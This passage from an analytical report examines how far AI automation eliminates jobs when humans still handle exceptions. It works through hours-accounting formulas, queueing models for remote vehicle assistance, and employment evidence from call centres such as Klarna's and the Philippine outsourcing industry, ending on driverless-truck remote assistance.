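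Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on occupations, combining lists of tasks, ratings of what AI could do and records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The steps that AI performed tended to come in unbroken runs. AI was more likely to do a similar step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps, and it did a smaller share of the job where the steps that suit it were scattered through the work. A tutor, for example, mixes preparation with constant back-and-forth with a student, whereas a lecturer can hand over the preparation in one block. The evidence is limited because a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and the records cover what people gave to Claude, not whether anyone lost a job.

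### Who keeps the redrawn job

Firms also decide which tasks belong together in one job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models this choice with tasks ranked by the expertise they need. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that gives routine tasks to an expert pays an expert's wage for them. If it gives them to someone else, that person must spend time working out what has already happened. Firms set the boundaries between jobs by balancing the higher wage against the extra time.

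Junior clerks at the shop might gather the facts of each dispute and leave the decision to a senior clerk, whose time is too expensive for gathering facts. If software takes over the fact-gathering but only someone who understands the dispute can direct it properly, the senior clerk does this in a few minutes and the junior job disappears. Gans finds that automation can preserve the top job in this way while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. But automating a task can instead split a job in two if the machine has standardised interfaces.

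In this example the number of exceptions has not changed and people still settle all of them, but fewer people are needed to do it. Gans, drawing on the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, describes a similar possibility for accounting clerks. If software takes over routine bookkeeping and leaves clerks with exceptions, problem-solving and client contact, fewer people qualify for the job, and wages can rise while employment falls. Higher pay for people who handle exceptions would therefore not show that exceptions protect the occupation.

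A firm that removes its junior jobs may later run short of senior staff. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never learned to run the plant by hand. The firm could pay to train people directly, or gamble that software will be able to do the senior job before the current holders retire.

### Whether new exceptions outpace learning

The list of exceptions keeps growing, for example when the shop starts selling furniture or the courier changes its claims procedure. Ansari and colleagues may be right that such changes make maintenance endless, but the amount of maintenance work depends on how long each change takes to learn.

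If ten new kinds of request appear each month and the agent takes six months to learn each one, there are about 60 kinds it can't yet handle at any time, the same number as in the shop's long tail. If learning takes one month instead, there are only ten. At 1.5 requests a day for each kind, the clerks' work falls from 90 requests a day to 15, even though new exceptions arrive as fast as before. The number of requests would have to grow sixfold to bring it back to 90. So Amodei's side of the argument can hold even if exceptions keep appearing, as long as the time from first appearance to reliable handling keeps falling.

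That time could stay long for rare requests. A kind of request that turns up 1.5 times a day gives the shop 50 examples in about a month, but one that turns up once a year would take 50 years. A software supplier that pooled records from 1,000 similar shops, however, would have 50 examples of the yearly case in under three weeks. Examples of other cases may also help, given the transfer that DiSorbo and colleagues found, and a written rule needs only one case.

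Each of these has a weakness. Shops have different policies and may not want to share their customers' records. A written rule helps only if the agent finds it and applies it correctly. Agents often failed to do this on Sierra's banking test.

Fraud is harder to deal with because fraudsters adapt to what the agent has learned. If the agent accepts torn shirts, dishonest customers have a reason to tear them. People will probably keep working against fraud for as long as it is profitable, but a small team at the software supplier, instead of refund clerks, could watch for new tricks on behalf of hundreds of shops.

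Nor does learning remove a legal limit on what the agent may decide.

The employment figures so far give Amodei's forecast little support. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports findings by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. McCrory found that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to other workers. The overall US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US Labor Department's list. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that developers fix nearly every weakness within months.

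Amodei's range of one to five years runs until May 2030, so figures from 2026 cannot refute his prediction, although the first year has passed without the predicted jump in unemployment. In his January essay he agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of what happens when firms keep their senior staff and stop hiring juniors. McCrory reports weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. The loss of junior roles would first show up this way, but a general hiring slowdown could look much the same. He does not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment by mid-2027.

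## How much work exceptions hold

The number of refund clerks the shop keeps depends more on how many hours the agent's handed-over requests take than on how many requests it hands over. If exceptions make up 15% of requests and take 15% of the hours, they occupy three of the 20 clerks, but if they take half the hours, they occupy ten. The view that exceptions protect jobs depends on this share of hours being large and staying large, while Amodei's argument depends on it continuing to fall.

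### Adding up the hours

*The Last Human Gate* deals with the reviews that a company carries out before it buys or builds software, but its method of counting hours works for any workflow. It compares human hours before and after automation over a fixed period, using these quantities:

- *N* is the number of cases, and *T* is the average human time per case before automation.
- *q* is the share of cases the system escalates, and *E* is the average human time each of those takes.
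- *C* is the average time people spend checking an ordinary case, counting unchecked cases as zero.
- *R* is the extra time for corrections and other rework, averaged over all cases.
- *U* is upkeep, such as updating the agent's instructions, and *U*₀ is whatever upkeep the old process needed.

The totals are then

hours before = *N* × *T* + *U*₀

hours after = *N* × (*q* × *E* + (1 − *q*) × *C* + *R*) + *U*

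Dividing the hours of work after automation by the hours before it, for the same volume, gives the share of the work that remains. A ratio of 0.4 means that automation has removed 60% of the hours, and a ratio above 1 means that it has added work. Hours still count if they move to another department or to the supplier.

For the refund shop, suppose that 20 clerks used to work 7.5 hours a day each, so that 1,000 requests took 150 hours, or nine minutes each. The agent now escalates 150 requests. The 90 it cannot solve take 24 minutes each and the 60 above the $200 limit take nine, for a total of 45 hours. Checking 100 ordinary refunds at two minutes each adds 3.3 hours, correcting ten wrong refunds at half an hour each adds five, and one person works full-time on upkeep. The total is about 61 hours, or 0.41 of the original 150, which is roughly eight people's work instead of 20. Exceptions,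 including the ten wrong refunds discovered late, account for 50 of the 61 hours.

On these invented numbers, both views are partly right. Exceptions are most of what the remaining people do, but 12 of the 20 clerks have no refunds to handle. The calculation leaves out duties that the agent never touched, such as arguing with the courier. Adding those hours to both totals would move the ratio closer to 1, but the change would come from those duties, not from exceptions.

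### Why the share of hours exceeds the share of cases

The shop escalates 15% of its requests, but those requests took 30% of the clerks' time even before the agent came, because most of them are hard. *The Last Human Gate* expresses this as

share of old hours in exceptions = *q* + Cov(*T*, *e*) / average *T*

where *T* is now the time that an individual case used to take and *e* is the chance that the system escalates a case of that length. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if *e* tends to be higher for longer cases.

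Suppose half of all requests take five minutes and half take 15, so the average is ten. The agent escalates 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, which is 20% overall. Before automation, the escalated requests took 2.5 minutes per request received (0.5 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 15), or 25% of the hours. The covariance term accounts for the five-point difference between the share of requests and the share of hours. If the agent instead escalated 30% of the short requests and 10% of the long ones, exceptions would hold only 15% of the hours. A spending limit can have a somewhat similar effect, since it escalates a refund on an expensive coat, which takes no longer than one on a cheap shirt.

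Some evidence suggests that systems fail more on bigger cases. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, found that models did best on tasks that take an expert under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. *Real-time structuring of the clinical information section for dopamine transporter SPECT reporting* describes a small language model that sorts doctors' notes for a type of brain scan into a standard form. Of 595 notes, 75% required no correction. The number of corrections rose with the number of items in the note (correlation 0.35), and just ten notes, under 2% of the total, accounted for about a sixth of all corrections. Some corrections may take longer than others, so these counts only suggest how unevenly the hours of work might be distributed.

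*The Last Human Gate* gives an example in which the system escalates 20% of cases, which used to take twice the average time and so made up 40% of the hours. If each now takes 50% longer, perhaps because someone first has to work out what the system did, the exceptions take up 60% of the old hours. Automating 80% of the cases then saves at most 40% of the work, and less if people also have to check ordinary cases or maintain the system.

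If the agent learns the easier exceptions first, the number of exceptions will fall faster than the hours spent on them. A shop that halves its escalations may still need well over half the people who handled them.

### When automating most cases adds work

*The Last Human Gate* also works through a company with 140 full-time posts spread over nine kinds of review. Weighted by workload, the agents escalate 23% of reviews, which used to hold 47% of the hours. The table splits the staff needed afterwards by type of work, under four sets of assumptions:

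| Assumptions | Exceptions | Checks on ordinary cases | Rework | Upkeep | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions take half as long as before; no rework or upkeep | 32.8 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Exceptions take as long as before; some upkeep | 65.6 | 10.7 | 0 | 9.0 | 85.3 |
| The same, with half an hour of rework per review | 65.6 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 89.1 |
| Exceptions take half as long again; heavier checks, rework and upkeep | 98.4 | 37.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 168.9 |

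The agents complete the same reviews in every row, more than three-quarters of the workload-weighted total, but in the last row the company needs 29 more posts than it had at the start. Exceptions alone don't cause the increase, since they require 98.4 posts, fewer than the original 140. The increase also depends on checks on ordinary cases at 35% of the old average handling time, two hours of rework per review, and twice the upkeep of the middle rows.

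These staffing figures are illustrative and rest on chosen assumptions, not measurements from a company. A firm in the last row would probably switch the agents off. The table does show that the share of cases automated is not enough to determine how many people a firm will need, or even whether it will need fewer. To cut the hours by 80%, the paper's target, people would have to handle each exception in less than 43% of the old time, with no time left for checks or upkeep.

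Upkeep matters most where cases are few. In another invented example from the same paper, a team spends 120 hours a month on five reviews of one kind, at 24 hours each. After automation it needs 174 hours, 66 of them for upkeep. With 95 such reviews a month and the same upkeep, automation would cut the hours by about 7%. This gives human work on rare kinds of case some protection from automation, though less where one agent can cover many of those kinds with the same upkeep.

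Checking AI output could also absorb the time that automation frees. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a model redesigns public-sector teams around automation and moves 92% of the freed time to work it reserves for people, mostly checking the AI's output, handling its exceptions and taking responsibility for results. This is a proposed use of the time, and a manager with a smaller budget might cut jobs instead. The checking tasks score around 0.5 for automation potential, so software may later take over some of them.

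### Measured times

Firms seldom publish the quantities used in the formula. The software company TinyFish writes in its newsletter that nobody has a reliable cross-industry figure for what exceptions cost as a share of operations. A few studies measure some of the quantities.

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that reads an invoice, fills in the required fields and sends it to a person if its confidence is low or the numbers do not add up. People spent about 45 seconds on each of these invoices, compared with about 120 seconds when they processed the same invoices entirely by hand. The screen shows the invoice beside the extracted fields and highlights the doubtful ones, so the reviewer corrects a form instead of filling it in. With 15% of invoices going to a person, exceptions would take about 6% of the hours once spent on all invoices, if the exceptions had taken no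 longer than the rest by hand. Exceptions handled in 38% of the old time would also narrowly meet the condition for an 80% cut.

Gosmar works for Tesisquare, whose engineers helped to build the system. The 45 seconds also exclude the worst cases. Of 955 documents, 29 bypassed the system, some because it did not recognise the format or the image was too poor, and the paper gives no handling time for them. The paper's main saving, from 23 full-time staff to seven, is a projection for 100,000 invoices a year, and it does not fit the measured times. At 120 seconds each, 100,000 invoices take about 3,300 hours, roughly two people's work, but the projection assigns 20 people to data entry and validation. Either the 120 seconds exclude most of the work or the projection starts with far too many people.

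Software can also shorten cases that a person still decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on court cases in which the person being sued has not responded. With an AI assistant, reviewers took 24% to 34% less time and were more accurate. At Taobao, by contrast, escalated chats took longer than those a person handled from the start. The difference is probably due to what the person receives, such as a nearly finished form in invoice review or a half-finished conversation at Taobao. The claim that exceptions take more work after automation therefore holds only for some handovers.

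Checking good output can take more time than handling the exceptions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in their test, finished about 90 times faster than the expert, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 355 minutes of human time, 12% less than without the model. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would spend 14% longer than without it.

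The assumption that the expert starts again after every lost comparison is too harsh, because other experts rated many of the losing attempts as acceptable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore gives a range. If failed attempts took no time to fix, the work would go 3.6 times faster, which is the limit as long as somebody spends 109 minutes reviewing each attempt. The saving could also be smaller than 12%, because that figure comes from multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length. The models failed more often on long tasks, so the redone tasks would be longer than average. If the failed 61% of tasks held more than 73% of the hours, there would be no saving. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) later reported a figure within the range: experts using AI spent about 23% less time on these tasks, counting prompting, waiting, review and correction.

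Better models should reduce checking, but not in proportion to their accuracy. Lijo models a worker who searches each draft for a mistake that takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to sort out if it slips through. The worker should check for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain a mistake and for less than one minute when 1% do. Below about 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time. Checking could therefore disappear fairly suddenly, which favours the view that the remaining work runs out. However, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low first requires checking 352 drafts without finding a mistake.

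The checker may also be software. Lijo had one AI model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it mostly skipped the checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Replacing human checkers therefore depends on somebody measuring the error rate properly.

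In older kinds of automation, exceptions may not be the main part of the work that remains. *A case study of lean digital transformation through robotic process automation* follows 11 hospital employees who verify medical expense claims. Software cut their combined time from 1,220 to 840 minutes, but 340 of the 380 minutes saved came from steps that the study classed as adding no value, and only 40 came from verification itself. More than two-thirds of the original time remained, largely because people still verified claims, and better handling of exceptions would have changed little.

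Upkeep can also be substantial. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* covers a medical laboratory that lets software release test results without a person reading them. Validating the software's rules on 3,000 hepatitis B reports took 452 hours by the old method, or about nine minutes a report. A new method that automated some of the steps took 275 hours. A laboratory does not repeat all this work every month, but it has to redo some of it when the rules change. The 177 hours saved also count against the idea that only people can do upkeep.

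### Calls for help from a fleet

A refund request can wait until tomorrow, but a driverless vehicle that has stopped in a traffic lane quickly needs remote assistance, meaning advice from someone at a distance who does not steer it. The fleet operator therefore has to pay people to be available as well as to answer, so exceptions take up more paid time than the time spent handling them. Vehicles can share helpers. According to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), no jurisdiction required one remote operator for each vehicle.

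The average number of calls in progress, known as the load, is

load = vehicles × calls per vehicle per hour × length of a call in hours

If each vehicle calls for help once every two hours and a call lasts six minutes, 200 vehicles produce a load of 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10. Ten people would not be enough, because calls come at random and a queue would build up whenever several arrived together. The usual solution is the square-root staffing rule, which *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) states as

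staff = load + *β* × √load

A higher *β* means more spare people and a smaller chance of waiting. In a large system, that chance depends on *β* alone. The idea goes back to the work of Erlang, and *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) credits Halfin and Whitt with formally introducing the mathematical setting behind it. With *β* = 1 and the same invented call rate, the rule gives:

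| Vehicles | Average calls in progress | People on duty | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 110 | 18 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,032 | 19 |

The standard queueing formula implies that with 13 people for 200 vehicles, somewhat more than a quarter of calls wait, and those calls wait two minutes on average. With 110 people for 2,000 vehicles, between a fifth and a quarter wait, for about 36 seconds on average. The larger fleet gets quicker help with fewer people per vehicle, and those people are busy 91% of the time instead of 77%.

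To keep 13 people on duty day and night, an operator needs about 55 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Sharing helpers reduces only the spare capacity. In a fleet of any size, one person can look after at most 20 vehicles on average, because each vehicle needs help for three minutes of every hour. Staffing per vehicle can fall below that level only if calls become rarer or shorter. If improved software cut calls to one every 20 hours, 2,000 vehicles would need 13 people, the same number that 200 vehicles needed before. The number of helpers depends on whether the fleet grows faster than the software reduces calls per vehicle.

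The square-root rule also assumes that vehicles call independently, but a snowstorm or a closed motorway can stop dozens at once. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) gives a more general rule, in which staff equals the average load plus *β* times its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the load varies. If calls always came in groups of 20, a load of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 32 instead of 10, and the fleet would need roughly 132 people instead of 110. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to a driverless taxi fleet, using New York taxi data and reports from the driverless-car company Cruise. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, even the largest bursts of calls in the paper require at most 1,000 people, the same number as a driver in every taxi.

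## Call centres: staffing after routine enquiries are automated

Call centres are the closest large-scale counterpart to the refund department. Their workers answer questions and settle problems by phone and chat, often for other companies, and language models can now do much of this work. According to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2025 that some kinds of job were "totally, totally gone" and singled out customer support. But if escalated enquiries are enough to keep staff numbers up, firms that automate most enquiries should still need most of their workers.

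### Which enquiries reach a person

Like the refund agent, an AI agent in a call centre looks up the account, then either settles the enquiry or passes it to a person. It does best with questions that many customers ask in similar ways. In Customer Experience Dive (2025), Forrester analyst Kate Leggett gives the example of resetting a password. She expects simple enquiries to become fully automated and more nuanced ones to go to people.

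The payments company Klarna automated 69% of its customer-service chats but, as TinyFish notes, still had to hire skilled freelancers for difficult identity-theft cases. An AI agent is poorly suited to settling these cases because the thief may have created the account records it relies on, and may even be the person asking for help.

Some customers want to speak to a person even when the AI agent could have resolved their enquiry. These enquiries become exceptions only because the company lets customers choose, so a better model will not remove them unless customers change their minds.

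AI also shortens the enquiries that people still answer. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* describes a worker in Athens who no longer writes notes or clicks through menus, and who may know the customer's problem before saying hello. Rogelberg's (2026) *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* cites a 2023 study led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which an AI assistant raised the hourly productivity of more than 5,000 support workers by 14% on average. At that rate, 12% fewer people could handle the same enquiries, even if the software completed none of them. A fall in staff therefore doesn't directly measure how many enquiries the software has taken over.

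### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna (2024) announced on 27 February that its new OpenAI-powered assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time human agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with a person, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and a typical matter took under two minutes to resolve instead of 11.

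Klarna automated two-thirds of its customer service chats, but its need for workers fell by much less. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed about 3,000 workers on average from outside suppliers and now needed "a little more than 2,000". If the figure of 700 is accurate, the need for workers fell by 23%.

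The remaining chats may have taken much longer than the automated ones, which would support the view that exceptions keep people in work. Alternatively, many of the 3,000 may have answered phone calls or done other work that the assistant never touched. If the automated chats used to occupy 700 people, the time per remaining chat depends on how many of the 3,000 worked on chats:

| Workers on chats before the assistant | Workers still needed for chats | Time per remaining chat, compared with an automated one |
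|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,300 | 6.6 times as long |
| 2,250 | 1,550 | 4.4 times as long |
| 1,500 | 800 | 2.3 times as long |
| 1,050 | 350 | The same |

The top row is hard to believe as an average. In the bottom row, the remaining chats are no harder than the others, and work outside chat accounts for the whole gap between two-thirds and 23%.

Klarna's figure of 700 is itself an estimate. If 700 people handled 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle nearly 3,300, or about one every three minutes of working time. If each conversation had taken a worker's full attention for 11 minutes, the assistant would have done the work of about 2,600 people. Workers can hold several chats at once, and some of the 11 minutes was probably waiting, so 700 may well be right, depending on how Klarna converted conversations into jobs.

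Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes. More than half of that fall came before the assistant's launch. Klarna (2026) reports that the company's own workforce shrank by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but that count never included the outsourced service workers.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski seemed to change course. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Customers would always be able to reach a person. But PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new recruits were a trial group working remotely, and that he hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human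 agents" at Klarna's suppliers. That would change who employs the workers without necessarily adding any. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he made clear later that month that Klarna was not retreating from AI.

By November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million in total. Klarna (2025) nevertheless reported that customer service and operations cost $53 million in the third quarter, up from $44 million a year earlier. The number of active customers had grown by 32%, which more than offset a fall of about 9% in the cost per customer.

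The assistant's workload grew by 22% while the number of customers grew by 32%, so it was not obviously taking a larger share of enquiries. Customer Experience Dive reports that a Klarna spokesperson still gave the share as two-thirds in May 2025. If that was a new measurement, the share left to people had barely shrunk in 15 months, which would count against Amodei's expectation that software quickly absorbs the remaining work. But the spokesperson's other figures match those from the launch month, so the two-thirds may also date from then.

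### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce, a business-software company that sells AI agents, reported a much deeper cut. Rogelberg recounts that in September 2025 chief executive Marc Benioff said he needed "less heads" and that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, 44% of the department, leaving 5,000 support workers to share the work with AI agents.

Benioff counted posts, whereas Klarna converted the software's output into an equivalent number of workers. A count of posts is better evidence that jobs were lost, but it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused, because a company can also close support posts by moving people to other departments or outsourcing the work. Exceptions may explain why Salesforce kept 5,000 people, but it still cut the other 4,000 posts.

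In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision within a month, TinyFish reports. Calls had risen, and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. TinyFish suspects that the bank had planned for the routine calls and overlooked those the system would not resolve. That is plausible, but calls can rise for other reasons, and 45 jobs are too few to show much about the industry.

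### When only the hard calls are left

If people receive only the difficult enquiries, each one should take longer. eSkill's *How the contact center workforce went from heyday to hard times* reports that the typical incoming service call is about 80% longer than in 2003. Most of that period came before language models, when websites and phone menus were already taking over simple requests. The figure is rough, and eSkill sells hiring tests.

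A longer average call does not by itself protect jobs. If half of a centre's calls take five minutes, half take 15, and software takes over all the short ones, the average rises from ten minutes to 15 although no individual call has become longer. The centre then needs 25% fewer staff hours. Staff numbers stay the same only if the hard calls take longer than before or there are more of them. The escalated chats at Taobao took longer, though probably in part because of the handover.

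Harder calls can also limit how many calls a person can take in a day. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that people can suffer something like "AI brain fry" when their caseload increases. AI may let each worker serve more customers, but only up to a point.

Staff turnover in US call centres averages between 30% and 45% a year, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Dennis Donovan, a consultant interviewed by the magazine, attributes the recent increase to competition over wages and the appeal of remote jobs elsewhere. He also says automation has raised the demand for strong problem-solvers. Average turnover was high long before AI agents, so it is difficult to tell from this figure whether hard calls drive people out.

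Difficult work makes turnover more expensive because new recruits need more training. eSkill describes four weeks in class and two weeks of closely supervised calls for a technology client, and up to 13 weeks of training for health care or finance. With 40% of staff leaving each year, about 5% of the workforce would be in training at any time under the shorter programme and 10% under the longer one. A centre that handles harder calls therefore needs a few more people on the payroll for the same number of calls, a small effect compared with Klarna's 23%.

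Managers also use the time that automation frees to give agents other work. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 85% of service leaders were giving human agents broader responsibilities as AI reduced the number of enquiries, according to eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?*. Some of the agents who stay will therefore be doing new duties rather than handling exceptions.

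Klarna's finding that customers were equally satisfied with the assistant and with people is hard to interpret, because the assistant took the chats it could finish and people got the rest. Customers might have rated a person higher than the assistant on the same easier enquiries. Shestakofsky expects some companies to keep people on the line even if models learn to handle complex problems, because customers want to feel like more than a number. If he is right, those jobs would survive because of customers' wishes, as on the third view.

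### Employment across the industry

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) gives the broadest count, using the firm's workforce data. Worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots.

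In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative employment. After the launch of ChatGPT, it stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring is an unlikely explanation. Offshoring cannot explain a worldwide fall, because it moves jobs from one country to another. AI is the obvious remaining explanation, though the timing alone doesn't rule out other changes particular to call centres, such as better self-service websites.

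People who leave call centres in these middle-income countries seldom move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

More cuts may follow. Revelio Labs reports that the call-centre company TP, formerly Teleperformance, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The chief executive of its rival TaskUs has said AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

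The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023. By April 2026 its count had fallen 3.7% to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline. The fall is unremarkable because the official count had ranged between 2.7 and 2.9 million since 2016. The Bureau projects a 5% decline over ten years, and Donovan expects one closer to 10%.

CMP Research counted 2,595,750 front-line customer-contact workers in 2025, already below the Bureau's projection for 2034, according to Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*. If CMP's count covers the same workers as the Bureau's, employment has fallen by 9% since 2023. Simple AI sells voice agents to call centres, so it has a reason to stress the decline.

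Call centres can make much of this reduction in staff without layoffs. A centre with 30% annual turnover that stops hiring loses about 5% of its staff in two months. In a survey reported by Outsource Accelerator, half of the service leaders had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months. Announced job cuts are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs have gone.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centre employment has so far grown. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports industry association figures of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025. The association forecast 1.73 million for 2026.

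The Philippine outsourcing industry as a whole, including back-office work, employed 1.9 million people in 2025 and had set a target of 2.5 million for 2028. In July 2026 its industry association, IBPAP (2026), replaced that target with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million, which means employment could fall. In *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, Zapanta attributes the lower targets partly to AI.

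Official headcounts may also miss some lost work. Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the call-centre company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees blame the loss of a contract with the US phone company Verizon, which may be unrelated to AI.

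Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers. He has an interest in reassuring clients, but the hurricane would have disrupted call centres there regardless of AI.

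### Why Philippine employment grew

Economists disagree about why the Philippines, a country so exposed to AI, was still adding call-centre jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that demand is elastic, so as AI makes each conversation cheaper, companies serve more customers through more channels and need more workers. He also notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, according to an updated version of Rogelberg's article.

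Slok's evidence is weaker than it looks. The 2 million call-centre workers he cites appear to be the workforce of the whole outsourcing industry, and the unemployment rate covers all jobs in the country and started from a pandemic year. If demand were elastic enough to create jobs across the industry, its worldwide employment should be rising, but Revelio Labs found that it was falling.

Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that AI has made it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering language barriers. She compares it with machine translation on eBay, which raised international exports by 17.5%. This would explain why jobs fell in rich countries and grew in the Philippines. The Philippines gained 60,000 contact-centre jobs in 2025, more than half the official US loss since 2023, but nobody has shown that the lost US jobs moved there. Donovan sees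 some US companies bringing work home because of rising overseas costs and concerns about quality.

Shestakofsky gives more weight to the problems that AI still cannot solve, which is close to the view that exceptions keep people in work. That view can explain why call centres everywhere still need workers, but not why the Philippines needed more of these workers while the United States needed fewer, since the same models serve both countries.

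The industry's account fits either Harrington's explanation or Slok's. Ayeng reports that Philippine contact centres ranked more work from existing clients as their main source of growth, followed by new clients and then AI and automation. In Manila Bulletin (2026), the country's outsourcing association expected growth in 2026 to depend on service centres that multinationals run for themselves, of which the Philippines has about 160. Clients may have sent more work because it became cheaper or because they closed centres elsewhere.

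Politics could soon affect call centre employment as much as automation does. In June 2026, Philippine and Indian companies were preparing to resist US plans to curb the industry, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). Restricting foreign call centres would cut employment in the Philippines, and perhaps raise it in the United States, even if the number of enquiries AI can handle stayed the same.

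The worldwide employment total does not show how much of the remaining work comes from exceptions and how much from elastic demand. If AI agents had taken over 20% of all enquiries, employment would be 5.3% lower whether the number of enquiries had grown by about 18% and each took as long as before, or the number had stayed the same and the enquiries left to people took about 18% longer than the old average. Telling these cases apart requires the hours people spend on the enquiries that AI passes on, measured before and after automation alongside the total number of enquiries. Neither Klarna nor Salesforce announced those hours with its job figures, although call centres routinely log the length of their calls.

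## Driverless trucks: who handles what the truck cannot

When a driverless truck meets a situation it cannot handle, someone has to advise it remotely or go out to it. Aurora hauls freight with empty cabs on highways in the southern United States, and Kodiak does so for an oilfield supplier in the Permian Basin. Judging by the available figures, these companies need far fewer people to help the trucks than they would need to drive them, which suggests that exceptions do not protect most truckers' jobs. However, the companies do not publish the most useful figures.

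### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their driverless vehicles from a distance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, described Aurora's procedure:

1. The truck's software meets a situation where human judgement would help, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. A specialist in Coppell, Texas, or in Pittsburgh opens a session and gives information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver.
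3. The software follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.
4. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Transport Topics' *Aurora's Driverless Trucks Prep for April Milestone* (2025) describes an exception from early 2025, when Aurora still had a backup driver at the wheel. A truck came upon a funeral procession, with a police motorcycle directing traffic. It slowed down and contacted a specialist, who looked at the scene and advised it to go ahead. To have someone present for such a short exception, a trucking firm has to pay a driver for the whole trip, while a specialist can go on to help another truck.

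The safe stop also lets Aurora employ fewer spare people than it would need if every request were an emergency, because a truck can wait at the roadside when an answer is late. The wait delays the truck, and it cannot be too long because a truck parked on a highway shoulder is still a hazard.

A remote assistant's advice can be wrong, and the software does not always reject it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo robotaxi. The car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Mistakes like this could lead regulators to require better-trained assistants, or more of them.

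### How many vehicles one person can cover

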